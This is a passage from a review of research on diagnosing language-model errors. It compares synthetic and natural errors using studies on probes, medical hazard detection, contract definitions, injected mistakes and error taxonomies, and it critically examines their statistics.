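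The method predicts whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly by copying this part of its activations from that prompt into several others that the model has answered correctly. If the answers to those prompts change as they should, the model probably tracked the position correctly in the new prompt, so the method predicts a right answer. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

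| Method | Familiar prompts | Names in another language | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the causal feature | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.815 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.444 |
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.650 |

On the reworded prompts, the ordinary probe did worse than guessing. It had apparently learned something that correlated with right answers in the familiar prompts but did not cause them.

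Copying causal features was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes to prompts that Huang and colleagues tried. It had less of an advantage on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where they knew little about how the model finds its answers. The method's main limitation is that someone has to work out the mechanism behind right answers first. Some features in early layers also predicted errors poorly even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

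### Hazards the model missed

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language-model errors in medical triage. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected only 65 of the hazards (45%), but linear probes on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

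Basu and colleagues tried to use this information to improve answers. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to pass information through thousands of named medical concepts that people can adjust. The table shows the results for each method at the settings they highlight.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
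| Adjusting random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying hazard features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best intervention left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues calculated the directions in the last two rows in the same way, as the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, so those rows are less independent than they look. The comparison also omits new false alarms, which matter because a model that flagged everything would correct every miss and lose no detections.

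Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its answers. They subtracted the share of hazards the model detected, 45%, from an AUROC, but the two measure different things. The 45% is also too low, because the scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better version of the program, the share rose to 73%, so about half of the original misses were probably scoring errors. Some of the corrections may likewise have changed only the wording.

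The probe's score may be inflated too. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that identified only a text's source would have an AUROC of about 83%. Vocabulary could account for much of the rest of the score, since the probe scored 96.4% at layer 0, before the model had done most of its processing. Testing the probe separately on each source would show how much it detects beyond style.

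Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags likely misses for a person to review. This doesn't require the model to use the information the probe detects, but the probe must work on real messages, and their sample of real messages contained only 12 hazards.

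## Do findings from synthetic tasks hold for natural errors?

Suppose a model miscounts the vegetables in generated lists because it skips items in the middle, and numbering the lines fixes this. A company that wants to count the overdue invoices in its email might expect that a model that is bad at counting vegetables will also be bad at counting invoices, that it will miss invoices in the middle, and that numbering the emails will help. Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, a large model may beat a small one at both tasks but miss invoices because it misreads dates, which numbering would not fix.

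### Predicting one score from another

Whether scores on counting vegetables in a list predict scores on counting invoices is a question of construct validity. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as openness to experience. Tests of the same construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). If vegetable-counting scores correlated as strongly with translation scores as with invoice-counting scores, that would be evidence that some models are better in general, but not that there is a separate ability to count.

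Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to measure this using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include object counting and "web of lies", a parity task in which people say whether others are lying. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Some of this correlation comes from model size, because larger models do better at most things. For example, two tests that each had a correlation of 0.7 with size would correlate at 0.49 even if they had nothing else in common. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation was 0.48.

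Kearns then fitted a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

f = w ln n + u, x = Lf + e.

Here n is the number of parameters, f is a list of abilities, and x is a list of rescaled scores. The weights w show how strongly size affects each ability, and the weights L show how strongly each ability affects each score. u is the part of the abilities that size doesn't explain, and e is the error specific to each test.

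A standard analysis of raw scores, which left out size, found that one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, which rescaled the scores and included size, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability mostly reflected size. However, rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have divided the dominant ability.

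As a more practical test, Kearns used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a new task, leaving out each task in turn. The prediction was fitted to the 80% of models that scored lowest on the omitted task, then used to predict the scores of the rest. The mean squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The error was 0.66 for object counting and 4.84 for web of lies. The rescaling exaggerates differences near chance level and near 100%, which may explain part of that gap.

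All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, and Kearns describes them as contrived. The study therefore tests whether scores on puzzles predict scores on other puzzles, which is easier than predicting performance on real work. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for models that read long texts, found that across 59 models, synthetic tasks such as finding a sentence hidden in a long document did not reliably predict performance on more realistic tasks. The correlation between counting capacity and METR's time horizon is more encouraging, but it did not clearly improve predictions.

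### Invented vocabularies and real contracts

Even when scores on one task predict scores on another well, models may fail at the two tasks for different reasons. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied one suspected cause of errors in both synthetic and real text. Contracts often give ordinary words a special meaning. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause may wrongly answer that the distributor must report misuse of a similar but unlisted name.

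The synthetic version used vocabularies invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of questions wrong when a common word had a new meaning, 25.3% when the word was invented, and 14.8% when a common word had its usual meaning. The model probably made the most errors on common words with new meanings because it fell back on the meanings it knew. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this result, because the invented words were the least familiar.

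They then supplied the missing definition, which should repair the errors if this explanation is right.

| | Invented vocabularies | Real contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6-terra |
| Accuracy without the definition | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy with the definition | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 209 of 229 | 163 of 320 |
| Right answers made wrong | 6 of 532 | 83 of 1,180 |

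The definition corrected 91% of the errors on the synthetic questions and 51% of those in the contracts. It also made some right answers wrong, so the total number of errors fell by 89% on the synthetic questions and 25% in the contracts.

Some of the corrections might have happened anyway. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each synthetic question ten more times without the definition, the majority answer was right for 38% of the original errors, far below the 91%. When the model instead explained the term from its own knowledge, it corrected a similar share, 86 of 229, but also changed 79 right answers to wrong ones. We don't know how many of the 163 corrections for the contracts would have come from asking again.

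The difference between synthetic and real text in the table may also partly have other causes. The two tests used different models, and the contract questions included disproportionately many hard ones. Models drafted the questions and most of the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions of each kind, both agreed with the answer key on 18 of the synthetic questions but only 13 of the contract questions. Some of the 157 uncorrected "errors" may therefore be right answers. Others may be real errors that the definition could not fix because it referred to another part of the contract. In one case, the answer depended on a blacked-out exhibit.

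Real text does not always make the repair less effective. On questions about the jargon of Reddit communities, the original glossary entries raised accuracy from 65.7% to 93.2%. This is weak evidence, though, because the models that wrote the questions had seen the entries, and the two checking models both supported only 3 of 20 answer keys.

The contract examples show that the error occurs in real documents, but not how often. Wu and Xiao did not sort the contract questions by whether the special meaning conflicted with the usual one, so they can't tell how many of the errors have the same cause as the synthetic ones. Adding definitions changed scores by at most 1.1 points on two existing contract benchmarks, which rarely depend on the exact scope of a term.

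### Inserted mistakes and a model's own

Researchers often insert a mistake into a chain of thought to see whether a model notices it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such mistakes teaches a model to correct its own. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In 20% of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four steps with wrong ones, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The researchers trained the models to write those words and the right step, but not the wrong one.

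They then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in a mistake. The program had inserted the mistake in half of the comparison, and a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions had made it in the other half.

| Model and task | Inserted mistakes recognised | Model's own mistakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
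| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising a mistake did not always lead to a correction. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted mistakes but only 40% of its own. Sometimes it wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. The training raised final accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

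Unrealistic inserted mistakes are an unlikely explanation, at least for multiplication. The researchers collected 100 solutions with real mistakes from each model and had the program generate 10,000 candidate mistakes for each step that had gone wrong. For 95% to 99% of the real mistakes, at least one candidate matched exactly.

The difference may lie in where the mistakes occur. The program inserts them at random, often at a step the model would have got right, so the wrong number conflicts with what the model would have written. The model's own mistakes occur where it assigns the wrong number a high probability, so they conflict less with its predictions. If this is right, tests with inserted mistakes will overestimate how well models can correct their own, however realistic the inserted mistakes look.

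Both kinds of mistake come from generated tasks, so this is not a direct comparison of synthetic and natural errors. But it shows that a repair for one kind of mistake can fail on the other, even when the questions are the same and only the origin of the mistakes differs. The models were also very small, and larger ones may generalise better.

### Generated mistakes and students' mistakes

Researchers who need wrong answers can also ask a language model to write them. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with real students' answers in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 maths problems and had models write another 224 in the role of students. Human experts graded both sets, and then four models graded them using the same marking scheme. The table shows how often each model's score differed from the experts' by at least two points.

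| Grader | Model-written answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Two human graders never differed by two points on a sample of 50 students' answers, so the marking scheme was not the main problem. Gemini 3 Pro's most common mistake was to give partial credit after a calculation error when the experts gave none.

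The models' mistakes were also less varied. Mao and colleagues turned each faulty passage into a vector that represents its meaning. The average distance from a mistake to its nearest neighbour was 0.114 for the models and 0.176 for the students. The step after a student's mistake was also harder for a language model to predict than the step after a model's mistake. A grader that does well on generated mistakes may therefore have learned to handle only a narrow range of mistakes.

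The students' answers also differed in having gone through handwriting recognition and translation, which may have introduced errors, although the researchers removed visibly damaged answers. When they rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in a standard style, 64 were still badly misgraded, so untidy presentation explains little of the gap. However, rewriting could not restore information that had already been lost.

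This study compares people's mistakes with models' mistakes, so it can't show whether models make different mistakes on synthetic and real tasks. It does show that asking a model to invent examples of errors is risky, so tests of systems that grade or correct people's work need to include some real mistakes made by people.

### When synthetic training does carry over

There is also evidence that synthetic tasks can help reduce errors on realistic ones. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023) used a task in which a model had to pick certain names from a list. Any name not on the list counted as a hallucination, a statement that the source text does not support. The researchers optimised a system message, the instructions placed before every prompt, to reduce these errors. The same message reduced hallucination in two models with 13 billion parameters on three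 realistic tasks, such as summarising meetings. Training the models' weights on the list task instead could make hallucination worse. The models are old, and the result is mainly of historical interest, but it tests a link to realistic errors that Liu and colleagues could only suggest for their flip-flop task.

The amount of synthetic data a repair or detector needs depends partly on how varied the real cases are. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on generated conversations to detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. It tested them on 14 separate collections of conversations, each representing one kind of case. For instruction following, these included needless refusals and answers that contradicted a supplied document.

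Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC at each number of training examples n:

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ).

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half its possible gain, so m measures how much data the probe needs.

| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
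| AUROC lost with 80 examples instead of 590 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.08–0.21 |
| Median m, all curves | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Median m, training only on the kind tested | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUROC on other kinds, generated examples | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real examples | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The first row is for Gemma 3 27B and generators that received a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests. A single kind of case is about equally easy to learn for all three concepts. Instruction following needs more data mainly because examples of one kind hardly help with another. For example, a probe trained to detect needless refusals learns little about detecting answers that contradict a document. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer explains 79% of the difference in data needs (on a logarithmic scale) for generated examples and 66% for real ones.

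Checkervarty's probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 when trained on real examples of the kind tested. When trained on generated examples of the same kind, they levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more examples were added. The generated examples apparently lacked something present in the real conversations.

The study covers only three concepts, and training a detector is different from diagnosing an error. But synthetic probing tasks probably have the same coverage problem. Ten thousand vegetable lists give a more precise error rate than a thousand, but they are still one kind of text. A few hundred lists, invoices, emails and meeting notes would better test whether an error occurs outside the original template. Researchers also need enough real cases to check a detector, which the hazard-detection study lacked.

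### Starting from the errors

The opposite approach is to collect wrong answers first and then look for patterns. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* describes a way to automate this with a language model. The model receives the question, a wrong answer, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, identifies the first major error, and gives that error a short label. It then groups the labels into categories and assigns every error to one of them.

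Applying this method to about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets produced 17 categories of error. The most common were logical errors, followed by omissions of something the question required. Omissions have received little attention, and a researcher who began with parity or counting would not have found them. On three difficult benchmarks meant to test reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors, such as calculation slips and missing parts of the answer, had little to do with reasoning.

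Counting errors were the eighth most common category, but this category covers missing or double-counting cases in combinatorial problems, such as working out how many ways five people can sit in a row. A model that makes these errors may still count vegetables correctly. The two kinds of error may have different causes, so their shared label does not confirm that the synthetic task captures a natural error.

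The labels are also uncertain. The model gpt-oss-120b assigned them, and another model did most of the checking. For each error, the checker chose between the assigned category and one other picked at random, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is much easier than choosing among all 17 categories, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often easy to reject. The two models may also make the same mistakes about why models fail.

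In the one comparison with human labels, which covered GPT-4o's errors on one benchmark, the method and an earlier manual analysis found similar proportions of each error type. However, similar proportions don't imply agreement on individual errors. Two people could each label half of the errors "reasoning" and half "knowledge" but disagree about every one.

These errors are more natural than those on generated lists, but they come from benchmarks rather than everyday use. The method also works best when a model explains its answer, so it leaves out many tasks where models give only a label.

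Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, go a step further and search for new failures. Their system starts with questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model write new ones, either on different topics or as close variants. It checks the answers with tools such as web search and Python. To decide which question to develop next, it calculates

E/n + β√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of new questions already derived from this one, E is how many of those the model got wrong, N is the corresponding number for the question one level up, and β sets the preference for less explored questions. Suppose N is 20 and β is 0.5. A question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.87, and one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 1.11. The system chooses the second because it has had so few attempts.

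The system then groups similar failures and has a model describe what they have in common. To keep the description from being too broad, the system also shows that model failures at the edge of each group and similar questions that the tested model got right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11 groups, compared with 2 among the errors on the original benchmarks. But Huang and colleagues report that, for five models, 32% to 51% of failures did not fit any group. Many errors may be one-off slips or share a cause that this kind of grouping can't detect.

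The search favours questions that produce failures, so its error rates do not estimate how often a model fails in normal use. Llama 3.1 8B got between 71% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the benchmark the search started from. Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the failures they had found, using 150 to 200 examples. The models improved on sets of error-prone questions and did no worse on ordinary benchmarks. This is evidence that the patterns are useful for training, but it does not show that the training reduces errors in real work.

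People can benefit from an error pattern only if they can also recognise it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found sizeable groups of questions on which a model is especially unreliable, but automatic methods were inconsistent at finding them. An attempt to teach people about a model's errors may therefore fail because the method described the wrong patterns, even if real ones exist.

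### From a natural error to a generator and back

A generator can separate the possible causes of an error, but the cause it isolates may produce few errors in practice. Researchers can guard against this by starting with a natural error, studying it with a generator, and then testing the explanation on new natural cases. The table shows how this would work for the school-bus problem, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up a whole number.

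| Step | What to do | Reason to stop or revise |
|---|---|---|
| Find a pattern | Collect real division problems where the model rounds up a whole number | The error happens only once |
| Reproduce it | Generate similar problems with whole-number answers | The model solves them all |
| Isolate the cause | Keep the story and change only the number, then keep the number and change the story | The error rate stays the same whatever changes |
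| Predict new errors | Choose new real problems by a rule fixed in advance | The predicted problems cause no more errors than others |

Vendrow and colleagues did much of the middle part. For the last step, their results imply that the model should round up prime answers more often than answers with many divisors in new problems from textbooks or real work. If their 20% error rate for prime answers also held there, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 independent problems with prime answers would be only about 1%, so even a small test could show that the synthetic rate doesn't carry over. Confirming a difference between 20% and 10% would take a few hundred problems of each type.

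Researchers should choose the new problems by their content, before they see the model's answers. If they collect only failures, they can't tell whether prime answers cause more errors or are just common in the collection. The person who checks the answers should not know which problems the explanation predicts the model will get wrong.

To test a repair for the contract errors, a researcher could ask each new question again without any addition, with the right definition, and with an irrelevant definition of the same length. Asking again without an addition measures how many errors disappear by chance, and the irrelevant definition measures the effect of extra text. The researcher should also repeat the questions that the model originally got right, since the definitions made 83 right answers wrong in Wu and Xiao's contract test.

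Correctly explaining a type of error and reliably fixing it may make little practical difference if it accounts for few of a model's errors in real work. If missing definitions cause 5% of a model's errors on contracts, and supplying them fixes 90% of those without causing new ones, the total number of errors will fall by only 4.5%. Synthetic tasks can help estimate the 90% figure, but estimating the 5% requires a representative sample of real work.
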